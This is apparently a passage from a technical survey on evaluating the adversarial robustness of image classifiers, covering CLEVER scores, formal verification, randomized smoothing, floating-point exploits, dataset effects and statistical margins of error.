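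Results for single images are more informative. On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, the attack found an adversarial example closer in ℓ2 distance than CLEVER's supposed lower bound for 15% to 25% of images, depending on which wrong label the attack aimed for. CLEVER was therefore certainly wrong on these images, though usually by a small amount. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4% of images.

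In ℓ∞, CLEVER never exceeded the attack's distance on those three networks, but it could be much lower. For the plain CIFAR-10 convolutional network, it averaged 0.002, while the best attack needed 0.018. Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap may mean there is a stronger attack that nobody has found. It may equally mean that the score is too pessimistic.

For nearly every image, a test found no significant departure of the maxima from a reverse Weibull distribution. This supports CLEVER less than it seems to, because the test mainly compares the bulk of the distribution, while CLEVER depends on its extreme end.

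### When the samples miss the slope

A few months later, Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which CLEVER fails completely. He put a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network to round every input value up to one of 255 levels. The network works almost exactly as before and is just as vulnerable. But the staircase is flat except at the jumps, so the gradient at randomly sampled points is almost always zero. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score.

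CLEVER's theory does not cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. The function then satisfies the theory's conditions, but the chance that a sample lands on a ramp can be made as small as desired. He added that rounding on a computer can have a similar effect, for example when a unit saturates and its gradient becomes exactly zero. Because CLEVER only estimates a bound and gives no warning when the estimate fails, a user who sees a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate is wrong.

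In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that they had designed the score for people who know how their network processes its input. Such a user can replace the staircase with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. Weng and colleagues tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two defences that mask gradients. One reduced each colour value from eight bits to three, and the other applied JPEG compression. For the rival label that was easiest to reach, neither defence raised the average CLEVER score, which was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with JPEG.

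The reply shows that an informed user can repair CLEVER, as Goodfellow had already acknowledged. But CLEVER can still fail without warning. It was attractive because it did not depend on anyone's skill at attacking, yet repairing it requires the same study of the defence as an adaptive attack.

The same reply introduced a version of CLEVER that takes curvature into account. If γ is the margin at the image, b the dual norm of its gradient there, and a an upper limit on the curvature nearby, a change of size ε leaves a margin of at least

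γ − bε − ½aε²

The score is the ε at which this expression reaches zero. With γ = 0.3, b = 2 and a = 10, it is about 0.116. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, with a random wrong label as the target, the original score averaged 0.049 and the new one 0.036, while the attack needed a perturbation of 0.264. Neither version was consistently higher. The higher of two true lower bounds is the better one, but both scores rely on sampled maxima, so the higher score may be wrong.

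### Scores that agree with attacks

More recent attack-free scores are often judged by how well they reproduce the ranking from a strong attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports such a comparison for the Robustness Diagnostic Index, which measures how well a network separates the classes in its internal features. The index runs about 30 times faster than an attack, and its rankings of CIFAR-10 networks have a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's. Without ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that the two methods put about 90% of pairs of networks in the same order.

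The index is accurate enough to decide which networks to test fully first, but not to separate close competitors, since it reverses about one pair in ten. The evidence for it also comes only from convolutional networks. A deeper limitation is that the index has been tested only against AutoAttack, so it has not been shown to work where AutoAttack fails, which is where an independent measure would be most useful.

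### Proving that no harmful change exists

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to an image alters the network's answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) explains two properties that a verifier may have. A verifier is sound if it never declares an image robust when it isn't, and complete if, given enough time, it recognizes every robust image. Soundness makes certified accuracy a lower bound on robust accuracy.

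The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range that each input value can take and computes the range of every unit, layer by layer. Suppose a network has two inputs, both equal to 0.5, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, so each input can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network computes

u = x₁ + x₂, v = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, margin = u − v − 0.2

u ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and v from 0.3 to 0.7. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the method cannot prove robustness. But u is lowest when x₁ is 0.4, and v is highest when x₁ is 0.6, so the two cannot happen together. Substituting the formulas for u and v gives a margin of 2x₂ − 0.7, which is never below 0.1. The network is therefore robust at this input, and the interval method failed to prove it because it bounds u and v separately, ignoring that both depend on x₁.

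Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by passing formulas through the network instead of plain ranges, but it has to approximate units that can switch between "on" and "off". For example, a unit whose input z lies between −1 and 1 might output 0 when z is negative and z otherwise. The verifier encloses this bent line between two straight ones, such as 0 below and (z + 1)/2 above. At z = 0 the true output is 0 but the upper line is at 0.5, and such errors build up over many layers.

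Exact verification removes the approximation by treating the two states of a unit separately. Tjeng and colleagues' method represents each unit's state as a variable that is either 0 or 1 and uses an optimization program to find the smallest margin within the budget. The image is robust if that margin is positive; otherwise, the solution is an adversarial example. The best current verifiers combine the two approaches in a procedure called branch and bound. They first compute linear bounds, and if those fail to prove robustness, they split the problem into two cases, with a chosen unit on or off. Each case has tighter bounds, and the image is robust if the verifier can prove robustness in every case.

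### A floor and a ceiling on the same network

Proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacks on the same images give an upper bound. The gap between them is the share of images that were neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. Besides the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, Ladner and colleagues report figures for four other networks, each on 10,000 test images with the same time limit. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

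| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Floor | Undecided | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The first network misclassifies 4,281 of the 10,000 images before any perturbation. Of the rest, 2,036 have known adversarial examples, 3,549 are proven robust, and 134 are undecided. The network's robust accuracy is therefore between 35.49% and 36.83%, so an attack-based estimate of 45% would be provably too high. If a better attack broke 50 of the undecided images, the upper bound would drop to 36.33%, and if a longer computation proved 50 others robust, the lower bound would rise to 35.99%.

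The networks with these narrow ranges were trained to be easy to verify, which lowers their accuracy. At 8/255, their clean accuracy is below 60%. Bartoldson and colleagues' network kept 73.71% under AutoAttack at the same budget, about twice the certified accuracy in the table. That figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it does not prove that their network is more robust, but attacks would have to become much stronger to close the gap. Ranking networks by certified accuracy therefore partly ranks them by how easy they are to verify.

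### How far proofs reach

VNN-COMP, the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, shows what verifiers can currently handle. In 2026, the main track had 3,373 tasks, some on image classifiers and others on aircraft controllers, power grids and databases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108.

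The 94% success rate is weak evidence of how well verification works on large networks, because the organizers' tasks have to fit within short time limits. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 tasks, selected to include many hard cases, from the networks in the table above and their two counterparts at 2/255. It solved 160 of 200 tasks from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, on networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

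Vision transformers, the architecture behind many current image systems, are even harder to verify. The competition's two examples have two and three layers, about 70,000 parameters each, and clean accuracies near 60%. ViT-B/16, the encoder whose accuracy collapsed under longer attacks, has twelve layers and about 86 million parameters. The competition also includes a network with 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 tasks for that network allow changes to only a single pixel. Parameter counts alone can therefore make verification look more advanced than it is.

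SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, combines a basic PGD attack with linear bounds and no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Part of both gaps is due to SuperSimple scoring on fewer sets of tasks, but simple methods clearly come much closer to the state of the art in finding failures than in ruling them out.

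Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and another program did so 94 times. Unlike an adversarial example, a statement without proof that an image is robust gives users nothing to check. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can confirm. Until then, they include some tasks with known answers, such as networks with hidden counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find.

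### Certifying a network by adding noise

Randomized smoothing scales to much larger networks because it never looks inside them. It builds a new classifier from an existing one. To classify an image, the new classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this answer cannot change within a certain ℓ2 distance:

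R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula follows from a limit on how fast these probabilities can change. When an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the noisy copies all move with it. In the worst case, the boundary of the region where the network answers A is flat and perpendicular to the move. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the runner-up's can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The radius is the distance at which these two values are equal. In the example, both reach 50% at a distance of 0.64.

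Many studies use a simpler formula, R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), which assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up. It gives the same 0.64 here, but it certifies nothing when pA is below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the full formula can still give a useful radius in such cases. For example, the radius is about 0.15 when σ = 0.5, pA = 0.4 and pB = 0.2.

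Testers cannot compute these probabilities exactly, so they estimate them. They usually run the network on 100,000 noisy copies of an image and use a lower limit for pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius, which cannot exceed about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and a larger σ allows certification at larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on noisy images. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowers clean accuracy from 81.3% to 51.5% and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 50.0% to 36.5%, but raises certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from zero to 23.8%.

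### Why the average radius misleads

Researchers often reduce these results to one number, the average certified radius. It is the mean of R over the test images, counting R as zero for any image the smoothed classifier misclassifies. It equals the area under the certified accuracy curve, just as the average minimal perturbation equals the area under the robustness curve.

Sun and colleagues show that a useless classifier can score well on this measure. They compare two classifiers on data with two equally common classes, with σ = 1. One always gives the same answer, so it is right half the time and noise never changes its output. The other classifies every image correctly, with pA = 0.9. The table shows how their average radius depends on the number of noisy copies per image.

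| Noisy copies | Always the same answer | Right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers reverses twice, although neither classifier has changed. With 100,000 copies, the useless classifier reaches about 1.9, while the other can never exceed 1.28.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises very steeply as the probability approaches 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Raising pA from 0 to 0.49 on a hard image adds nothing.

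Sun and colleagues tested whether this bias could explain published progress by training networks to concentrate on easy images. They discarded hard images partway through training, showed the network easy ones more often, and searched for noise that would still cause errors on them. On CIFAR-10, this gave a higher average radius than any of the methods they compared it with. The table shows certified accuracy at several radii with σ = 0.5. CAT-RS was the best earlier method.

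| Training | Average radius | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Easy images only | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The newer methods lose accuracy at small radii and gain it at large ones. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are real progress, and someone who expects large changes might well accept the losses. But the average radius hides this trade-off. They found ten papers that customized a model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of these based the claim on the average radius without showing an improvement at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at many radii, or the full distribution of pA, which depends much less on the number of noisy copies.

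### What a certificate covers

A certificate holds for one norm, and converting it to another usually makes it much weaker. On CIFAR-10, a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees robustness in ℓ∞ only up to 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255.

Methods certified in different norms can be compared when the region certified in one norm contains the region in the other. An ℓ2 radius of 1.75 is just large enough to cover every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255. The best smoothed network in Sun and colleagues' comparison, with σ = 1, has a certified accuracy of 23.1% at that radius. The network in Ladner and colleagues' table, trained specifically for ℓ∞, has 35.49% at 8/255.

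A certificate also applies to only one image. A user cannot infer from a certified accuracy of 35% whether the next photograph from a camera is safe. The user would have to run the verifier on that photograph, and even then the proof would only show that the answer is stable. Without knowing the right label, the user could not tell whether it was correct.

### When rounding breaks the proof

Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to contradict a complete verifier. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then used the verifier to find the allowed change that came closest to causing a misclassification, and added random noise of about 0.0000002 per value until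 rounding errors changed the network's prediction. This produced an adversarial example within a budget that the verifier had certified as safe.

These images lie almost exactly on the limit of what the verifier can prove. Few ordinary test images do, so the effect on certified accuracy is probably tiny. The problem matters more when an attacker can choose the original image, because the attacker can then pick one for which the guarantee fails.

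Similar borderline cases affect the competition. In earlier years, its organizers accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the budget, to allow for rounding, so one program could correctly prove a network robust while another received credit for a counterexample. Since 2026, the altered input must satisfy the limits exactly. Ladner and colleagues still allow an error of 0.0001 in the network's output, but a counterexample that needs this allowance no longer counts against a program that reports a proof.

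Szász and colleagues exploit rounding in a more damaging way. Rounding can make a computer's result depend on the order in which it adds numbers. In standard double precision, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A unit that computes such a sum can detect which machine or software is running the network. Szász and colleagues built these units into a handwritten-digit network as hidden switches that make it give wrong answers. One version had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when the network processed ten images at a time instead of one.

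They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the altered networks. A verifier passed if it certified none of the 100 test images.

| Hidden switch | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Precision of the arithmetic | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

The hardest version adds 512 ones, then a huge number, and then subtracts the huge number. In that order the total is 512, but if the huge number comes first, every 1 is lost and the total is 0. None of the eight computing environments in the study used an order that triggered this switch, so its danger is theoretical. The precision switch worked in practice, and no verifier detected it.

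This attack requires tampering with the network before it is verified, so it does not cast doubt on the certified accuracies that researchers report for networks they trained themselves. It matters to a company that receives a network from an outside supplier and uses a verifier to decide whether to accept it. Szász and colleagues prove that interval methods can be sound for a deployed network if its computation is deterministic and the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding. The verifier's proof then applies only to that combination of hardware and software, and changing the graphics processor or even the number of images processed at once could invalidate it.

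## How does the test data change the result?

Most published robust accuracies are measured on very few sets of test images. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 186 robust networks on RobustBench's leaderboards: 118 for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. The 156 CIFAR results all come from photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels. The choice of images matters because robust accuracy depends on the test data as well as on the network and its training. Altering pixel values in ways that barely affect what the images show can nearly double robust accuracy.

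### The same task with different pixel values

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, start with a theoretical argument about transforming every image by a rule that never turns two different images into the same one. A classifier can undo the transformation and answer as before, so the lowest possible error on unattacked images stays the same. Robust error can change, because the transformation may alter the distances between images. For example, if one class always has the value 0.2 and another 0.8, a boundary at 0.5 withstands any change smaller than 0.3. Dividing all values by ten moves the classes to 0.02 and 0.08, which are just as easy to tell apart without an attack, but no classifier can now withstand changes of 0.03.

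Their own example uses inputs with d values, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At first, the label depends on whether the first value exceeds 1/2. A perfect classifier fails under an ℓ∞ attack only when that value is within ε of 1/2, so its robust error is 2ε. Ding and colleagues then rearrange the inputs so that the label depends on whether the sum of all the values exceeds d/2. Perfect clean accuracy is still possible, but an attacker who shifts every value by ε now moves the sum by dε. The perfect classifier's robust error becomes at least

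1 − 1/(4dε²)

With 3,072 values, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and a budget of 8/255, robust error goes from 6.3% to at least 91.7%. The actual figure is almost 100%, because the sum has a standard deviation of 16 and the attacker can move it by 96. A classifier that always gave the same answer would do better under attack, with a robust error of 50%.

To see whether real images behave similarly, Ding and colleagues made several versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on that same version, so no network faced unfamiliar data. They smoothed the MNIST digits, which gave them soft grey edges, and also made a purely black-and-white version. For CIFAR-10 they used "saturation", which pushes each pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

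x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same, but a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16. The table shows results under PGD, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
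| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fully saturated | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between the original CIFAR-10 and p = 16, clean accuracy after ordinary training falls by 2.1 points, while robust accuracy after adversarial training rises by 36.2 points. Full saturation does destroy information, since accuracy after ordinary training drops to 80.3%, but most of the robustness gain comes well before that point.

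The CIFAR-10 attack took only ten steps, so some of these figures may be too high. Ding and colleagues obtained a similar result with proofs, which do not depend on the strength of an attack. With one certified training method, the provable robust error was 3.00% on black-and-white MNIST and 37.70% on the original digits.

The version of the data can also determine which network is more robust. Ding and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one four times as wide as the other. On the original CIFAR-10, the narrower network had a robust accuracy of 45.5%, compared with 43.2% for the wider one. On the p = 4 version, the wider network had the higher robust accuracy, at 64.0% compared with 60.4%.

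Saturation is an artificial change, but cameras and photo software routinely apply gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power γ. A mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.66 at γ = 0.6 and 0.38 at γ = 1.4. Across this range, clean accuracy after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, but robust accuracy after adversarial training varied widely. The same training method could therefore score very differently on two collections of the same objects under different lighting.

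A dataset that is harder to classify is not necessarily a harder test of robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, ordinary training reached 92.7% accuracy and adversarial training reached 65.3% robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to black-and-white outlines, ordinary accuracy fell to 88.3% but robust accuracy rose to 86.6%.

### Why the score moves

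In the extreme case where every pixel value is exactly 0 or 1, a network can remove any change smaller than 0.5 by rounding, so an attack within the usual perturbation budgets need not reduce its accuracy.

The versions in between are harder to explain. Ding and colleagues first considered whether saturation limits the attack, since a value at 0 can only rise and a value at 1 can only fall. When they let the attack leave the permitted range, robust accuracy on fully saturated CIFAR-10 fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%, so this limit was not the cause.

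Ding and colleagues then looked at the distance between classes. Saturation pushes images farther apart, and versions with larger distances tended to have higher robust accuracy. To test this explanation, they rescaled other MNIST versions to lower contrast until their average ℓ2 distance between classes matched the 6.85 of a smoothed version. Robust accuracy was 89.6% on the smoothed digits, 94.9% on the rescaled originals and 98.5% on the rescaled black-and-white digits. Distance therefore accounts for at most part of the effect, and they found no complete explanation.

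However, changing the training data is no substitute for adversarial training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats a well-known experiment that rebuilds the training images to keep mainly the patterns a robust network relies on. Ordinary training on these images gave some robustness at small perturbation budgets. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

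### How far apart are the classes?

Even if distance does not explain every score, it limits which budgets make sense. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves such a limit for linear classifiers. If two classes are equally common and a linear classifier labels every image correctly, the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the boundary is at most half the distance between the average images of the two classes. This follows from the distance formula, because averaging the margins over both classes cancels the constant b and leaves only the difference between the class averages, measured along the weights.

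Fawzi and colleagues calculated this limit for two tasks, after rescaling every image to an ℓ2 length of 1. The limit was 0.14 for telling handwritten 4s from 5s and 0.06 for telling airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. More flexible classifiers can exceed the limit. The most robust one they trained averaged 0.32 on the digits, but only 0.06 on the photographs.

They suggest comparing such figures with the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class, which was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. The classifier's robustness was about 44% of that distance on the digits and 15% on the photographs. The shorter distance between classes in the photographs therefore explains only part of the gap in robustness.

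For any classifier, the limit is half the distance between the two closest images with different labels. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures this distance in ℓ∞ for the training images of four datasets. The four include SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

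| Dataset | Budget they used | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The CIFAR-10 distance is smaller than the 0.27 that Risse and colleagues reported, but either figure gives a limit more than three times the usual budget. The SVHN limit is much lower, so a budget of 16/255 (about 0.063) would be possible on CIFAR-10 but would force errors on SVHN.

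Yang and colleagues also prove a converse. If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size r. It picks the nearest class, which works because an image changed by r is still at most r from its own class and at least r from every other.

That classifier requires every possible image of each class, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues trained some ordinary networks with access to the test images to check that such networks could represent a solution. On CIFAR-10, one of these networks reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% under attack at a budget of 0.031. Low scores on CIFAR-10 therefore reflect how hard it is to learn robustness from the training images.

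Half the smallest distance is an upper limit on sensible budgets, but smaller budgets are not guaranteed to be safe. The limit for MNIST is 0.369, yet Tramèr and colleagues edited digits by hand within a budget of 0.3 and changed what people saw in a quarter of them. The edited digits were new images, which a distance measured between existing images does not account for. Adding images to a dataset can reduce the smallest distance but cannot increase it.

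### Wrong labels

A few labelling errors can invalidate this measurement. SVHN's training set contained the same image twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, so the smallest distance between classes was zero. Yang and colleagues got a distance of 0.094 only after removing three of the 73,257 images: those two copies and one other faulty image. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures each appeared twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog.

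Robust accuracy is much less sensitive to wrong labels because it is an average. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, a network that always gives the right answer scores 99%. The wrong labels matter mainly when two networks' scores differ by about the same percentage, since one network may be losing points for correct answers.

Correctly labelled training images can also reduce robustness if they are hard to classify. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of adversarial training, that adding hard examples raises clean accuracy on hard test images but lowers robust accuracy on them. Two training sets of equal size can therefore produce different robustness because one contains more hard examples.

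### Image size

Larger images give an attacker more values to change. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) shows this by adding plain grey borders to small greyscale images. The borders contain no information about the label, but networks trained on the padded images were more vulnerable.

The most systematic evidence comes from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, each at a single size. They measured how large a change an attack needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly, using mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to the individual values. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as images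 get larger.

An adversarially trained ResNet-50 on pictures of vegetable seeds appears less robust at 400 pixels than at 64 when measured by MSE, but more robust when measured by ℓ2. The required MSE fell from 0.000242 at 64 pixels to 0.0000432 at 400, which is a drop in the typical change per value from about 4 steps to 1.7 on the 0–255 scale. The required ℓ2 change rose from about 1.7 to 4.6. The directions differ because MSE is the squared ℓ2 length divided by the number of values, and the larger image has 39 times as many values.

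MSE is the fairer measure here, because the pictures show the same things at every size. Doubling an image's width and height by repeating each pixel doubles the ℓ2 length of any pattern already added to it, but leaves the MSE unchanged. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) likewise scales the ℓ2 budget with the image's side length when it holds the change per pixel constant, and finds that larger test images then bring only marginal gains in ℓ2 robustness.

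The same study did find a benefit in ℓ∞, where its networks were most robust at test sizes of 256 or 288 pixels, larger than the training size. This does not contradict the 192-network study, which trained a separate network for each size. Larger test images also improved clean accuracy, and this gain can outweigh the attacker's advantage up to some size.

The best network changed with image size too. On the seed pictures, an adversarially trained EfficientNet was the most robust at 64 pixels, and ResNet-50 was the most robust at every larger size. When networks had to identify which image generator had made a picture, three different architectures led at different sizes. The winner at 400 pixels used JPEG compression as its defence, but this result is uncertain because Pintor and colleagues broke a JPEG defence by repairing the attack.

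Defences can also reverse the effect of image size. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) found that undefended networks were almost always more robust on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. With compression defences and small attack budgets, networks tended to be more robust on larger digits, probably because compression destroys too much of a tiny image.

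### Chest X-rays

These problems also combine outside the standard benchmarks, in medical imaging. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, reviewed 16 earlier studies and found that every one had used a single X-ray dataset. They tested seven networks on 5,120 images from each of three datasets, with 18 possible diseases. An X-ray can show several diseases at once, so they used two scores. The top-1 score measures whether the network's most probable disease matches the reference, and the top-3 score is the share of its three most probable diseases that match.

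The table shows results for six networks with the same architecture under a 25-step PGD attack at 1/255. NIH, CheXpert, PadChest, MIMIC and RSNA are collections of X-rays.

| Network trained on | NIH images, top-1 | PadChest images, top-1 | NIH images, top-3 | PadChest images, top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 3.3% | 21.4% | 13.9% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 19.5% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 12.1% | 34.9% | 53.6% |
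| MIMIC | 8.2% | 17.5% | 27.9% | 49.3% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 7.2% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| Three datasets combined | 4.8% | 8.6% | 32.1% | 37.7% |

The NIH network is the most robust on NIH images by the top-1 score but only fourth by the top-3 score. On PadChest images it ranks fifth and last. Familiar data does not reliably give a network an advantage, since the CheXpert network kept only 0.9% on CheXpert images, while the NIH network kept 34.4%.

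Comparing architectures gave equally unstable results. When both were trained on the combined data, a DenseNet beat a ResNet on CheXpert images in top-1 score (5.6% to 2.6%) but lost in top-3 score (19.1% to 30.9%). In another test, the attack pushed networks towards diseases that rarely occur with the correct one. The RSNA network scored zero on both accuracy measures, but it had the lowest mean squared error of the six networks and so looked the most robust by that measure.

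Some of this instability may come from the attack. When Ghamizi and colleagues raised the budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, the top-1 score rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. A working attack cannot do worse with a larger budget, and Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few.

The reference labels are also uncertain. Radiologists disagree about many X-rays, and software extracted the NIH labels. An attack that changes a network's diagnosis may therefore move it from one expert's opinion to another's.

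### How much of a difference is chance?

Even with a suitable dataset, good labels and a strong attack, the score depends on which images happen to be in the test set. If the images are a random sample and a network's robust accuracy is p, the 95% margin of error for n images is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

The margin is widest at p = 50%, where it is ±9.8 points for 100 images, ±3.1 for 1,000 and ±1.0 for 10,000. It would be ±0.6 for SVHN's 26,032 test images and ±4.6 for the seed dataset's 450. Halving the margin requires four times as many images, which takes a lot of computing time when every image needs a long attack.

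When two networks are tested on separate samples of 1,000 images, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about ±4.4 points, because both scores contain chance error. Testing both networks on the same images usually narrows the margin, because much of the chance error is shared and cancels out.

The gain appears only if the analysis compares the networks image by image. Suppose that 1,000 images give the following results:

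| | B correct under attack | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A correct under attack | 480 | 50 |
| A fails | 20 | 450 |

A's robust accuracy is 53% and B's is 50%. The 930 images on which they agree don't show which is better, so the comparison depends on the other 70. If A and B were equally robust, we would expect each to win about 35 of these. By McNemar's test, a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

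The margin for the difference can also be calculated directly. If b is the share of images that only A gets right and c the share that only B gets right, it is

1.96 · √( (b + c − (b − c)²)/n )

With b = 0.05 and c = 0.02, the paired margin is ±1.6 points, so A's three-point lead is clear. If the two scores were treated as independent, the margin would be ±4.4 points and the lead could be due to chance. Separate samples would need about seven times as many images to reach a margin of ±1.6 points. Pairing helps less when the networks fail on different images, and not at all if their failures are unrelated. It also requires results for each image, which cannot be recovered from two published percentages.

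Some differences exceed the margin of error even without pairing. The two network widths whose ranking reversed in Ding and colleagues' experiment differed by 2.3 points on the original CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points on the saturated version. With 10,000 test images, the unpaired margin is about 1.4 points, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the reversal. The margin does not include variation from retraining the networks, which could still change the scores.

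The margin of error in a CIFAR-10 score of 43.2% ± 1 applies to photographs like those in CIFAR-10. It doesn't account for a weak attack or a change of dataset. Saturating the same photographs moved the result by up to 36 points.

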